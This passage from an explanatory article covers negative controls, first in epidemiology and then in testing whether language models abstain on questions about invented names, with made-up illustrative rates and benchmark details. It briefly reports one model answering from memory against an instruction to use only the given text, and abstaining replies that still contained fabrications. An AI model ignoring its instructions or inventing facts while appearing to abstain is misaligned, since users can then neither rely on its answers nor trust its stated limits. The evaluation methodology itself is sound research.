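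Both intervals include 1, so a rule that treats every non-significant control as null would pass both. But the AstraZeneca result is compatible with a bias that removes three quarters of the cases and with one that more than doubles them, so it provides almost no information despite the enormous databases. Núñez and Matthews note the lack of formal guidance on how common a control outcome needs to be. They advise researchers who planned a control analysis to run it anyway and acknowledge its imprecision.

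Even the Pfizer result could miss a bias that matters. If a hidden factor affected swimmer's ear only a tenth as strongly as myocarditis, a 20% bias in the myocarditis result would show up as a bias of roughly 2% in the control, which an interval from 0.96 to 1.03 could not distinguish from no bias. A power calculation for a control should therefore start from the smallest bias that would matter in the main result and work out how large that bias would be in the control.

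### Errors in the records

When researchers use the father's smoking as a control for the mother's, they often get both answers from the mother. She is likely to report her own smoking more accurately than his. Sanderson and colleagues examined what such errors do to the comparison. They started from the model

y = β₁E + β₂C + γU + ε

where y is the child's outcome, E is the exposure (the mother's smoking), C is the control (the father's), U is a hidden confounder and ε is random noise. The hidden confounder had a correlation of 0.4 with both E and C, and its effect on the outcome, γ, was 0.2. The control had no effect, so β₂ was 0.

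In one set of simulations, they classed the top 20% of values for E and C as exposed and the rest as unexposed. They then switched 10% or 50% of the records to the wrong category. At 50%, a record is no better than a coin toss. They regressed the outcome on the recorded exposure and the recorded control together, and subtracted the control's coefficient from the exposure's. A researcher might report this difference as the effect after allowing for confounding. The table gives the difference for six combinations of errors, calculated by adding the biases they reported to the true effect.

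| Wrong records of exposure | Wrong records of control | Estimate when the true effect is 0 | Estimate when the true effect is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.000 | 0.183 |
| None | 10% | 0.046 | 0.235 |
| None | 50% | 0.140 | 0.340 |
| 10% | None | −0.047 | 0.069 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| 50% | None | −0.140 | −0.157 |

The second row is the likely situation with parents who smoke. The mother's smoking has no effect, but confounding gives both parents a coefficient of 0.140 when the records are perfect. Errors in the father's records lower his to 0.093, so the mother's is larger and her smoking appears to have an effect. If the father's records are as random as coin tosses, his coefficient falls to zero and there appears to be no confounding.

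If the errors are in the exposure instead, a real effect can disappear. With 10% of the mother's records wrong and the father's all correct, about two thirds of the true effect is lost. When both parents' records have equal errors, the estimate is correct if there is no effect, but a real effect of 0.2 is estimated as 0.122.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use a control exposure to calculate the size of an effect. They also could not give a general rule for the direction of the error. Their simulations use only a few values, and real mistakes are often less random than flipped records, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to any particular study, but that is no reason to expect real errors to be easier to deal with.

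### Associations with another source

A negative control may reveal a real bias other than the one its users were looking for. Trang and colleagues discuss an English-language study of flu vaccination and asthma attacks in which family doctors asked about asthma during the vaccination appointment and entered earlier attacks under that day's date, so the attacks seemed to happen on the day of vaccination. They suggest gout flares as a control, since doctors would record these in the same way. An analyst who used gout to look for confounding would find an association caused by the wrong dates, and might spend a long time searching for a hidden difference in health to explain it.

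Bias can also come from an attempt to remove confounding. Some studies of COVID-19 vaccines and myocarditis excluded everyone who caught COVID-19 during the study, because the infection can itself cause myocarditis. Suppose that both infection and myocarditis are more common in winter. Unvaccinated people are then more likely to be excluded in winter, so the unvaccinated time that remains comes disproportionately from the rest of the year. Vaccination prevents some infections, so more of the vaccinated winter time stays in the study. The vaccinated time therefore includes a larger share of winter, and more myocarditis, even if the vaccine has no effect on the heart. Trang and colleagues propose acute kidney injury as a control for this problem because it is also more common in winter and after COVID-19. But if it showed an association, researchers could not tell from that alone whether the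 exclusions or an ordinary confounder was responsible.

Sometimes the bias affects only the control. In a COVID-19 vaccine study that uses flu as a control outcome, people with flu symptoms may postpone their vaccination. Few flu cases will then occur just before vaccination, so flu will seem to become more common after it. A main outcome that doesn't make people postpone vaccination would be free of this bias, so the flu result would be a false alarm.

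The severity of an outcome can help separate the explanations. Núñez and Matthews rank outcomes by how likely they are to go unnoticed, with headaches and mild pain among the most likely and deaths the least likely. Suppose a treatment should affect neither headaches nor major fractures, but is associated with more reported headaches and not with more major fractures. Closer monitoring of the treated group is then a more natural explanation than poorer health. This is only suggestive, since severe outcomes may also have more confounders.

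### Controls that disagree

Researchers who use several negative controls, which seems safer than relying on one, have to decide what to do when the results conflict. In the study of multiple sclerosis and childhood infections, two of the three control exposures showed statistically significant associations, according to OHDSI. A researcher who had used only the third would have found no significant association.

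Averaging can hide a conflict altogether. Bots, Belitser and colleagues repeated their analysis without the people who had a COVID-19 diagnosis during the study. Swimmer's ear was then 12% more common after the first dose of the Moderna vaccine (ratio 1.12, interval 1.02 to 1.23) and 14% less common after the third (0.86, interval 0.79 to 0.93). Each result suggests a bias, though in opposite directions. If one averages them in the usual way, giving more weight to the more precise figure, the result is about 0.96, with an interval from roughly 0.91 to 1.02. That would pass as null. (The calculation treats the two results as independent, which is only approximately true because they share a comparison period.)

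The same control outcome gave different results for different doses. The third dose came months after the comparison period, so other things may have changed in the meantime. Averaging across doses hides these differences, so it is better to report each dose's result separately and identify which one most resembles the main comparison. For a claim about first doses, that would be the first-dose result.

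### Synthetic controls

When good negative controls are hard to find, researchers can try to create them. *Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting* (Wyss, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) does this for studies of medical records, which may contain hundreds of variables about each patient. Researchers use these variables to estimate each patient's chance of getting a treatment, then reweight the patients to make the treated and untreated groups comparable. LASSO, a statistical method for making these estimates, shrinks the influence of weaker variables, sometimes to zero. Too much shrinkage leaves some of the recorded confounding in place.

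To find out whether this has happened, they create a synthetic negative control exposure, which is a fake treatment with no effect on anyone. Roughly, the steps are:

1. Estimate each patient's chance of getting the real treatment from the recorded variables.
2. Keep only the patients who did not get it, so that its effects cannot interfere. Draw patients from this group at random, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original study.
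3. Let a computer assign the fake treatment at random, with odds proportional to each patient's estimated odds of getting the real one.
4. Run the planned analysis on the fake treatment. Any effect it finds must be an error.
5. Repeat this many times (500 in their simulations) and average the results.

This avoids the problem with gatifloxacin, because a label that a computer assigns afterwards cannot have caused anyone's illness. It can also catch errors that a standard check misses. In one simulation with 1,000 recorded variables, of which 100 affected both treatment and outcome, the reweighted groups met the usual threshold for balance on every variable. The estimated treatment effect was still badly biased, particularly in the smaller samples. Tests with the fake treatments detected the bias but underestimated its size.

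Simulated negative controls cannot reveal bias from unrecorded variables. Suppose a database contains patients' ages but not their frailty. In reality, a frail 80-year-old is less likely to get the flu vaccine than a robust one. The simulation assigns a fake vaccine using only the recorded data, so it gives both patients the same chance of receiving it. At any given age, the fake-vaccinated and fake-unvaccinated groups will be equally frail on average. An analysis that adjusts properly for age will therefore find no effect of the fake vaccine, even though frailty still confounds its estimate for the real one. Wyss and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the method only as a way to screen for poor adjustment on recorded variables. A real control, such as deaths before the flu season, is harder to justify, but unrecorded frailty does affect it.

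### The case for using them anyway

People who favour negative controls mostly accept these criticisms but reply that a control was never supposed to settle a question alone. Sanderson and colleagues recommend triangulation, which means comparing results from methods that are open to different biases. If the results agree, a single flaw is less likely to explain them all.

In the COVID-19 vaccine study, for example, the researchers used a control outcome and also calculated how much of an apparent tripling of myocarditis a hidden confounder could explain. A confounder as strong as COVID-19 itself, which has been linked to an 18-fold increase in risk, could reduce the ratio from 3 to 1.40, so it could not explain the whole increase. This calculation does not depend on swimmer's ear sharing any risk factors with myocarditis, so it adds information that a second ear condition would not.

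Triangulation is a fair defence if the methods have different weaknesses, but three analyses may agree only because they all ignore frailty. Penning de Vries and Groenwold are more sceptical than most. They argue that routine use of negative controls may not strengthen the evidence unless researchers have good grounds for the assumptions or know how much violations would matter. They add that ordinary statistical adjustment also relies on untestable assumptions.

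The 2026 guidance by Bots and colleagues proposes several remedies, most of which researchers need to apply before seeing any results. Researchers should name the bias they are worried about and predict its direction, preferably with a causal diagram. They should also decide how closely the control has to match, such as whether it must share every confounder or only the most important ones, and whether the effects must be similar in size or only in the same direction.

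For drugs, Bots and colleagues set out a demanding search for evidence that the drug in a proposed negative control might cause the harm it is paired with. The harm should be absent from the drug's label and from the literature on drug-induced disease. Large studies should have tested for a link and found none. There should be no convincing case reports, no similar pair of drug and harm with a known link, and no experimental evidence of a link, such as from animal studies. It would be hard to show that gatifloxacin meets the requirement about similar pairs.

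Under the guidance, researchers should also state in advance what will count as a null result and consider whether the control analysis has enough statistical power. If there are several controls, one suggestion is to rank them beforehand by how well they meet the assumptions, so that nobody can favor the most convenient one later. If researchers abandon a dataset because of a control result, they should publish that decision, since the control may have been flawed. Both researchers and reviewers can use a checklist for the reporting.

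These remedies would prevent many of the failures above with little effort, but a researcher can complete the checklist and still be wrong about whether the control shares the hidden bias.

Negative controls in tests of language models can fail in the same ways. The table includes synthetic controls as an eighth row because matching test items on a list of known cues has the same limitation.

| Failure | How it shows | Counterpart in an abstention test |
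|---|---|---|
| The control does not share the bias | A null control beside a bias that another method finds | The control uses odd place names, but the model is wary only of odd drug names |
| The control is not null | Outside evidence of a real link | A rewording meant to keep the evidence intact deletes a unit that the answer needs |
| Biases cancel | A null overall, with associations inside subgroups | An odd name makes the model decline more, and a quiz format makes it guess more |
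| Too little power | A wide interval that includes no effect | Twenty control items cannot distinguish a five-point change from none |
| Measurement error | Results change when someone rechecks the records | The grader counts hedged refusals as answers more often in one condition |
| The association comes from selection or measurement | It disappears when the exclusions or recording rules change | The tester drops garbled replies, most of which came from odd-name items |
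| Controls disagree | Separate results point in opposite directions | Odd drug names raise abstention, odd surnames lower it, and the average is zero |
| The control reflects only recorded variables | A null synthetic control beside an association in a real one | Answerable twins match on every cue the tester listed but differ in one that nobody listed |

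## Stating the claim and choosing the controls

The claim that a model declines questions about drugs that do not exist describes its behaviour, and a list of made-up drugs is enough to test it. Saying that the model declines because it lacks the evidence is a causal claim. The same score can seem to support both claims, so testers should write down which one they mean before they write any questions.

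To make a causal claim testable, the tester has to specify what will change, what will stay the same and what result to expect. Suppose that a model has to answer questions from a short passage about a clinic's medicine cabinet. A tester might claim:

*Deleting the number that the question asks for makes the model abstain much more often, whatever the medicine is called. Swapping a familiar medicine for an invented one makes little difference, as long as the evidence stays the same.*

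A model can satisfy either sentence without the other. For example, a model that answers everything satisfies the second, since no name makes it abstain. The tester should also choose numbers for "much" and "little" in advance. The claim covers only supplied-text questions and one surface cue, the name, so a model could pass and still be misled by a trick format.

### How the terms carry over

In an abstention test, the exposure is missing evidence and the outcome is abstention. The confounder is a surface cue that occurs alongside missing evidence, such as an odd name.

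| Role | Example from epidemiology | Abstention test |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Having the flu vaccine | Missing evidence |
| Outcome | Death during the flu season | Abstention |
| Confounder | Frailty | An odd name |
| Control exposure | The father's smoking, in place of the mother's | An odd name with the evidence present |
| Control outcome | Death before the flu season | Declining a task on the same name that needs no evidence |
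| Positive control | The link between the mother's smoking and birth weight | Missing evidence with only familiar words |

The confounding arises differently in the two fields. Frailty keeps people away from the clinic, but an odd name doesn't cause evidence to be missing. Instead, the benchmark builder creates both the odd name and the lack of evidence by deciding to ask about something that does not exist. In a causal diagram, arrows run from this decision to both the missing evidence (X) and the odd name (U), and another runs from the odd name to abstention (Y). X and Y will then be associated even if missing evidence has no effect on whether the model abstains.

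This problem is easier than frailty because anyone can write a passage about an invented drug and include or leave out the answer.

An odd name may have unusual letter sequences and may split into more tokens, the fragments in which a model reads text. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, compared famous athletes with fabricated ones. If one name of each kind were picked at random, a tester could use the token count alone to identify the fabricated one about 68% of the time with one model's tokens and 61% with another's, compared with 50% by guessing. Using the same name with and without the evidence keeps all these features constant, so the tester does not have to know which of them affects the model.

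### Why an invented name alone is not a control

A closed-book question about brastovexin combines the cause being tested, missing evidence, with an odd name. It is therefore the treatment condition, and the name being fake does not make it a negative control. The experiment still needs a control that keeps the odd name but supplies the evidence, just as a biologist testing a plant extract needs a dish with the solvent alone.

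Even carefully worded question pairs have this problem. The pairs in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* differ only in the name, but in a closed-book test, replacing the real name also removes whatever the model had learned about the real thing.

Plainer names don't solve the problem either. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombines pieces of real terms and names into more than 62,000 non-existent ones. Some, such as "Delta Air train crash", contain only ordinary words, so their spelling doesn't show that they are invented. But the combination is still unfamiliar, and the model still has no evidence about it.

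### The exposure control: an invented name with the answer supplied

An exposure control keeps the invented name and supplies the answer. For example:

*The clinic keeps brastovexin on the top shelf. On Monday there were 40 boxes of it. The cabinet is next to the window.*

In this example, a passage states how many boxes of brastovexin there were on Monday, and the question asks for that number. The comparison uses the same passage and question with "paracetamol" in place of "brastovexin". If the model declines more often for brastovexin, missing evidence cannot be the reason, because both passages contain the number.

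A passage giving the number of boxes in an unnamed clinic makes a better control than a leaflet giving the drug's dose, though the leaflet might seem more natural. The leaflet has two problems that the clinic passage avoids. The model has already learned the usual dose of paracetamol, so the familiar version would either be answerable from memory or contradict that knowledge. With an unfamiliar drug, declining to repeat the dose might be reasonable caution.

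Condition 1, no causal link, requires that the evidence actually be present. This is hard to ensure when a language model writes the items. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to invent news stories and questions about them, then discarded the 42.5% of questions that the model couldn't answer from the sentences that were supposed to be sufficient. If such items stayed in an exposure control, a model would be right to abstain on them, and the tester would wrongly attribute the abstention to the name. The paracetamol version offers some protection, since a badly written passage should make the question harder to answer with either name.

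The name must not hint at the answer, or the two versions will contain different evidence. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three models to label a person's gender from texts that did not mention it, and all three often guessed from the first name. A drug's name does not hint at the number of boxes on a shelf.

The second condition is a shared bias, meaning that the invented name must push the model toward abstaining as strongly in the passage as in the original test. Using the same names in both helps but does not guarantee this. The word "brastovexin" might make a model abstain when it appears in a bare question, but not after a passage has used it as an ordinary term. A null result would then be good evidence about questions with supplied text but weak evidence about closed-book questions.

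NeoQA is a useful model for this control. Its people, companies and events are all fictional, and each question appears either with all the articles needed to answer it or with an essential one removed, so the evidence changes while the names stay the same. The multiple-choice format includes an option for unanswerable questions, so a model can always abstain. However, NeoQA has no version with familiar names. If a model wrongly chose the "unanswerable" option when the articles were sufficient, the results would not show whether the cause was the unfamiliar names or the difficulty of the question.

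### The outcome control: a task that needs no knowledge

An outcome control keeps the name and changes what the model has to do with it. For example, the tester might ask how many letters are in "brastovexin". The question contains everything needed to answer it, so lack of evidence can't explain an abstention. The tester compares the model's abstention rate for such names with its rate for familiar ones, preferably of the same length, such as "paracetamol", which also has 11 letters.

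The first condition is easy to meet here. Not knowing what brastovexin does has no bearing on whether one can count its letters.

The second condition is the weak point. A model may have learned to be wary of odd names only when asked for facts about them, in which case it would count their letters normally and the control would not detect the wariness. The ear-infection control in the water chlorination trial had the same weakness. A null result on letter counting is therefore only mildly reassuring. A large difference would be more informative, because it is hard to think of a good reason for counting the letters of "paracetamol" but refusing to count those of "brastovexin".

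The tester should compare abstentions and ignore wrong counts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that models tended to count letters less accurately when a word split into more tokens. Invented names often do, so more errors on "brastovexin" might have nothing to do with caution. The splitting could even affect abstentions a little, if a model declines because the counting is hard. Asking the model to copy the name or write it in capitals would be safer.

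A tester could make the task more like a factual question, so that it is more likely to trigger the same wariness. For example, the tester could supply the sentence "Brastovexin is on the top shelf" and ask which shelf it is on. But this is the exposure control with a very short passage. For supplied-text questions, then, most of the evidence comes from the exposure control. The outcome control is mainly useful for closed-book questions, where the tester cannot supply the answer without changing the kind of test.

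### The positive control: familiar words with the answer removed

The positive control uses the paracetamol passage and removes the sentence that decides the answer:

*The clinic keeps paracetamol on the top shelf. On Monday a nurse tidied the cabinet. The cabinet is next to the window.*

Every word is familiar, and a new sentence replaces the removed text so that the passage isn't conspicuously short. If the model responds to missing evidence at all, it should abstain more often here than when the passage gives the number.

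A positive control must deliberately break the first condition. The missing sentence has to be able to cause abstention, so the answer must not be elsewhere in the passage, easy to guess or in the model's memory. The second condition still applies in a modified form, with the same instructions and answer format as the rest of the test, so that anything preventing the model from abstaining there would also prevent it here.

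How the tester removes the evidence can greatly affect how often a model abstains. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, took questions that came with a passage and either deleted the passage or replaced it with an irrelevant one. On answerable questions from a well-known reading test, GPT-4o, now an old model, abstained 5% of the time with the right passage, 40% with no passage and 100% with an irrelevant one, even though both altered versions lacked the right passage. Without a passage, the model may well have answered from memory, since the test was based on Wikipedia. An irrelevant passage is itself an obvious cue to abstain. Removing one sentence from an otherwise relevant passage avoids both problems.

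The same study shows why a positive control is necessary. On a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine, none of the six models abstained when the passage was irrelevant, and they tended to answer "no" instead. If someone had tested the effect of odd names in that format, every model might have shown a difference of zero and seemed unaffected by them, when no model was abstaining for any reason.

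A failed positive control may mean that the test is broken, or that the model really is insensitive to missing evidence, which is what the tester wants to find out. Running the same items on other models, or on people, can help to decide between these explanations. Current models can do this sort of task. Wang and Song gave three of them short texts about people with famous names and asked for each person's occupation, using only the text. When the text contained nothing about work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose "cannot determine" every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 83.2% of the time. A model that never abstained on such items would be unusual, and the items would not explain its failure.

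### The two-by-two design

Evidence can be present or missing, and a name can be familiar or invented, which gives four combinations. The exposure control and the positive control are two of these, and each differs from the ordinary answerable item in one way. The abstention rates below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Evidence | Name | Role | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Familiar | Ordinary answerable item (*a*) | 4% | 4% |
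| Present | Invented | Exposure control (*b*) | 6% | 71% |
| Missing | Familiar | Positive control (*c*) | 78% | 12% |
| Missing | Invented | Usual unanswerable item (*d*) | 84% | 85% |

An ordinary invented-name benchmark compares only *d* with *a*. The difference is 80 percentage points for model 1 and 81 for model 2, so the models look equally good, with model 2 slightly ahead. Adding *c* makes it possible to split the difference into two parts:

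*d* − *a* = (*c* − *a*) + (*d* − *c*)

The evidence part, *c* − *a*, is the effect of removing the evidence while the name stays familiar. The cue part, *d* − *c*, is the effect of then making the name odd.

Model 1: 80 = (78 − 4) + (84 − 78) = 74 + 6

Model 2: 81 = (12 − 4) + (85 − 12) = 8 + 73

Model 1 abstains on the usual items almost entirely because the evidence is missing, while model 2 abstains almost entirely because of the name. If asked about the paracetamol passage with the number removed, model 2 would make up a number 88% of the time.

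The exposure control, *b*, does not appear in this formula. One could equally change the name first and the evidence second:

*d* − *a* = (*b* − *a*) + (*d* − *b*)

This gives a cue part of 2 and an evidence part of 78 for model 1, and a cue part of 67 and an evidence part of 14 for model 2. The two routes roughly agree for both models, but the next table adds two more invented models for which they disagree badly.

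| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates for *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* (%) | 4, 6, 78, 84 | 4, 71, 12, 85 | 4, 80, 78, 84 | 4, 5, 6, 85 |
| Usual contrast (*d* − *a*) | 80 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| Effect of missing evidence, familiar name (*c* − *a*) | 74 | 8 | 74 | 2 |
| Effect of missing evidence, invented name (*d* − *b*) | 78 | 14 | 4 | 80 |
| Effect of invented name, evidence present (*b* − *a*) | 2 | 67 | 76 | 1 |
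| Effect of invented name, evidence missing (*d* − *c*) | 6 | 73 | 6 | 79 |
| Interaction (*d* − *c* − *b* + *a*) | 4 | 6 | −70 | 78 |

Under the first formula, model 3 has the same evidence part (74) and cue part (6) as model 1. Yet it declines 80% of questions about invented names even when the answer is provided. Only the exposure control shows that a strange name or a missing answer is enough on its own to make model 3 decline.

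Model 4 abstains only when the evidence is missing and the name is odd. It seems to check for missing evidence only when the name is odd, and otherwise to answer whether or not the evidence is there. Its 81 points cannot be meaningfully divided between the missing evidence and the odd name, because neither has much effect alone.

The last row measures how far the two effects depend on each other. *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives this formula as the standard measure of how far the combined effect of two exposures exceeds the sum of their separate effects. It also equals the difference between the two routes' values for the evidence part. If it is small, as for models 1 and 2, either split gives a fair summary. If it is large, the tester should describe the four rates and not attempt a split.

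Epidemiologists face the same choice when two causes act together. For instance, oral contraceptives and a certain gene mutation each raise the risk of blood clots, and researchers want to know the risk for women with both. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guide, describes a layout that shows the separate and joint effects, so that readers can judge the interaction in more than one way. An effect can be larger when measured as a difference but smaller when measured as a ratio. For model 1, removing the evidence raises the abstention rate by 74 points with a familiar name and by 78 with an invented one, but the ratio is 19.5 with the familiar name and only 14 with the invented one. Differences are usually the better choice for abstention, since a ratio can be very large just because a model almost never declines answerable questions.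 Publishing all four rates lets readers calculate either measure.

### Published tests with a similar design

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a full two-by-two design. It uses 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and ten versions of each with invented names and altered numbers. Some of the questions have answers in the text, and others ask for information that it lacks.

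When the information was missing, the names made little difference. On questions that would have required reasoning, the rate of correct refusals changed by −5.5 to +4.2 points across nine models, and for six of them the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the notation above, this suggests that *d* − *c* is small.

When the text stated the answer outright and the answer changed with the names, all nine models were less accurate on the invented versions, by 1.9 to 9.3 points. This drop is harder to interpret because the benchmark scores accuracy, so the lost points could be wrong answers or abstentions, and only abstentions would raise *b*. A tester using these texts as an exposure control would have to score abstentions separately.

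Wang and Song found a large gap between familiar and invented names in one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but for a different reason than in model 2. They inserted the names of 995 public figures, and matched synthetic names, into identical texts. When one text said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden, Luna gave her occupation as entertainment. Across texts that did not mention work, Luna supplied the famous person's real occupation 17.0 points more often for the famous names than for the synthetic ones. It gave 167 occupations for famous names, of which 163 were correct. The other two models showed no such gap.

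It is much more likely that Luna answered from memory when it could than that the synthetic names made it more cautious, but the abstention rates alone can't distinguish the two. When the name was familiar and the text gave no evidence, Luna still had evidence from training, though using it broke the instruction to use only the text. To measure the effect of the name alone, the missing fact has to be one the model could not have learned in training, such as the number of boxes in the clinic's cabinet.

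Their study also offers a simple check on the names. They first showed the models each name alone and asked whether it belonged to a specific real person. Luna and Gemini identified 14.5% and 19.9% of the synthetic names as belonging to real people. When the researchers misspelled a famous name by one edit, the three models linked it to the right celebrity 66% to 95% of the time, so an invented name that resembles a real one too closely may be familiar to a model.

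### Is unfamiliarity a good reason to abstain?

In closed-book tests, at least, an unfamiliar name may be the only sign a model has that the evidence is missing, which is a serious objection to treating the name as a mere surface cue. A model that has never encountered the word "brastovexin" has good reason to decline, just as a pharmacist does when they have never come across a drug's name.

Epidemiologists distinguish a confounder from a mediator, which is a step on the path from cause to effect. Suppose a vaccine saves lives by producing antibodies. A researcher who compared only people with the same antibody level would find no benefit, because the comparison holds fixed the step through which the vaccine works. On this view, a tester who holds familiarity fixed makes the same mistake. For model 2, the 73 points attributed to the odd name would then count as evidence-sensitivity, with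 familiarity as the mediator.

Some results in PhantomBench are consistent with this. Jung and Gonen compared abstention on invented terms and names with abstention on rare and common real ones, over 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type. Abstention rates for invented items had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare items and 0.31 with those for common items. Models apparently treat things that don't exist much like things they have rarely seen. For rare items, abstaining because of unfamiliarity would often be the right decision.

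The objection holds for the narrow claim that a model won't invent facts about non-existent drugs. If a developer wants to know only that, it doesn't matter whether the model declines because of the name, and an ordinary invented-name test is enough. The objection fails for the broader claim that the model abstains when it lacks the requested fact, because a model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about its bearer. Although the model probably lacks the fact if the name is new to it, recognizing the name is poor evidence that it has the fact.

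*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that the gap between recognising a thing's name and knowing a fact about it, such as its founding date, widens as the thing becomes more prominent. In the paper's example, thousands of texts mention a famous bridge but only a small fraction give the year it opened, so a model gets far more practice with the name than with the date. Fame is therefore a bad guide to whether a model knows a specific fact, and a model that relied on familiarity would be most overconfident about the best-known things.

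Psychologists have separated the two in people by studying the "feeling of knowing", the sense of knowing something one can't currently recall. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had people learn pairs of words, with one word as the cue for the other. Seeing the cue word earlier in an unrelated task made people more confident that they knew its partner but didn't help them recall it. Producing the partner themselves, instead of just reading it, improved recall but didn't affect the feeling. In a later experiment with general knowledge questions, however, prior exposure to either the cue or the answer increased the feeling. *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992) similarly concluded that an early feeling of knowing depends on familiarity with the terms of the question, not on partly recalling the answer.

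Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that cue familiarity and what a person can bring to mind both matter, but that familiarity has its effect first. What the person can bring to mind has an effect only if the cue was familiar enough to make them keep searching. A language model that worked this way would look like model 3, looking for the fact only when the name was familiar and otherwise declining to answer. These experiments don't show that language models work this way, but they are a reason to test for it.

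### Famous names with unrecorded facts

To separate familiarity from knowledge in a closed-book test, the tester can pair a famous name with a fact that nobody recorded.

| | The model could have learned the fact | The model could not have learned the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | When did Tower Bridge open? (*a*) | How many people walked across Tower Bridge on 3 March 1974? (*c*) |
| Unfamiliar name | Almost no such questions (*b*) | What is the usual dose of brastovexin? (*d*) |

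A model that relies on familiarity will give a number for the pedestrians but decline to give a dose, while a model that is sensitive to whether it has the fact will decline both. This also answers the point about mediators. If the model uses unfamiliarity to detect missing evidence, that method is incomplete, and *c* shows how often it fails. Model 2, with its 12%, would make up a figure for most questions like the Tower Bridge one, even if it is right to be cautious about brastovexin. Model 1 might also use familiarity, but it must be using something else too.

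Testers can rarely prove that no one recorded a fact. Someone may have counted the pedestrians on Tower Bridge on a given day and published the result. Testers can reduce the risk by choosing events that no one had any reason to write down, or by asking about things that happened after the model's training ended. Each approach can introduce a new cue, because questions about trivial events may sound like jokes, and a recent date may be enough to make a model decline to answer. The answerable questions should therefore include some equally trivial facts that are well known, such as the name of Alexander the Great's horse.

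Abstentions on these items may also look different. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions by type and found that, for common things, models more often declined to give the detail while assuming the thing existed. For example, a model may reply that no pedestrian count is available for that date, without doubting that the bridge exists. The scoring has to count both this reply and "I know of no such drug" as abstentions.

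The remaining combination, an unfamiliar name with a known fact, rarely occurs in a closed-book test, because a model that has learned a fact about something has usually seen its name. Obscure real things come closest. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* includes a group of these, such as lower-league athletes and small villages, as a middle category between famous and fabricated names. But it selected things that the models almost certainly could not describe, and testing this combination requires obscure things about which the model does know the relevant fact.

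Such items are hard to find. If the tester counts a fact as known only when the model answers the question, the abstention rate for known facts will be zero by definition. The tester has to check whether the model knows the fact in some other way, for example with several multiple-choice questions, and then ask the open question separately. Even then, the model will pass a few of these checks by lucky guessing, and it would be right to abstain on those facts. Supplying the answer in a passage is more reliable, but the result then applies to supplied-text questions and only indirectly to closed-book ones.

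## What tests with invented names have measured so far

Most published tests with invented names are closed-book, so the name is odd and the evidence is also missing. They cannot fully separate these two causes of abstention, but they measure how often models accept a fictitious name as real, how much the wording of the question matters, and whether models treat fictitious things like obscure real ones. The largest is PhantomBench, by Jung and Gonen.

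### How PhantomBench makes its names

Jung and Gonen start with real names in 17 categories, including diseases, legal terms, festivals, elections and accidents.

To invent technical terms, their program first makes new words by splitting real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joining the start of one to the end of another. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The replacements can also be real words, as in "levamisole dermatitis".

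For events, places and creative works, the program looks for phrases that recur within a category, such as "Battle for", and attaches a rarer piece from the same category. This produces "Battle for Wagner" and a fictitious conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

The program generated 109,573 candidates, and some were bound to exist, so Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion web pages, papers, books and other documents with about 2.6 trillion tokens. They tried four patterns of capital letters and rejected any candidate that appeared even once. This removed 31,001 names, or 28%. Most of these were clear cases, since 83% of them appeared at least three times. A tester who recombines real words without searching for the resulting names should expect many of those names to be real.

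After thinning out overused phrases, they had 62,411 names, of which 36,901 were technical terms.

### Names that turned out to exist

A name can be missing from Dolma and still exist, because the collection ends in 2023 and an exact search misses variant spellings. Jung and Gonen ran two further checks on 2,260 of the names.

In the first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web and flagged 104 names (4.6%) as existing. In the second, the same model wrote variants of each name intended to keep its meaning, and 156 names (6.9%) had at least one variant in Dolma. The second figure is probably too high, because 13 of the 42 flagged names that the researchers inspected by hand had matched a variant with a different meaning.

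Removing the flagged names barely changed the results. Across 64 rates, the average change was 0.34 percentage points for the first check and 0.36 for the second, and no rate changed by more than 1.70 points. But anyone who uses fifty of these names in a small experiment should expect two or three to be real and search for all of them again.

Vagueness may be a bigger problem. Two people rated how plausible and how specific a sample of names sounded, on a scale of 1 to 5. Names of invented events, places and works scored 2.64 for specificity, against 3.62 for rare real ones. A model might decline a question about the "Polish Amarante municipal election" because the name is ambiguous, rather than because the model has no information about the election. The sample included only a dozen real names of this kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

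### Who decides what counts as abstaining

The models reply in their own words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each reply abstains. Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of replies that do not abstain. To check the judge, they had four people label 120 replies, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

All 120 replies were about invented names. The check therefore supports the hallucination rates but gives little evidence of how well the judge recognises abstention on real concepts, which matters for comparing real concepts with invented names. A later check on *types* of abstention did include real concepts. In that check, the judge agreed only moderately with humans, though no less than the humans agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.42 against 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

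An abstaining reply can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstaining replies by hand and found false claims in 17% of them. For example, one model correctly said that there was no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

### The same names in different questions

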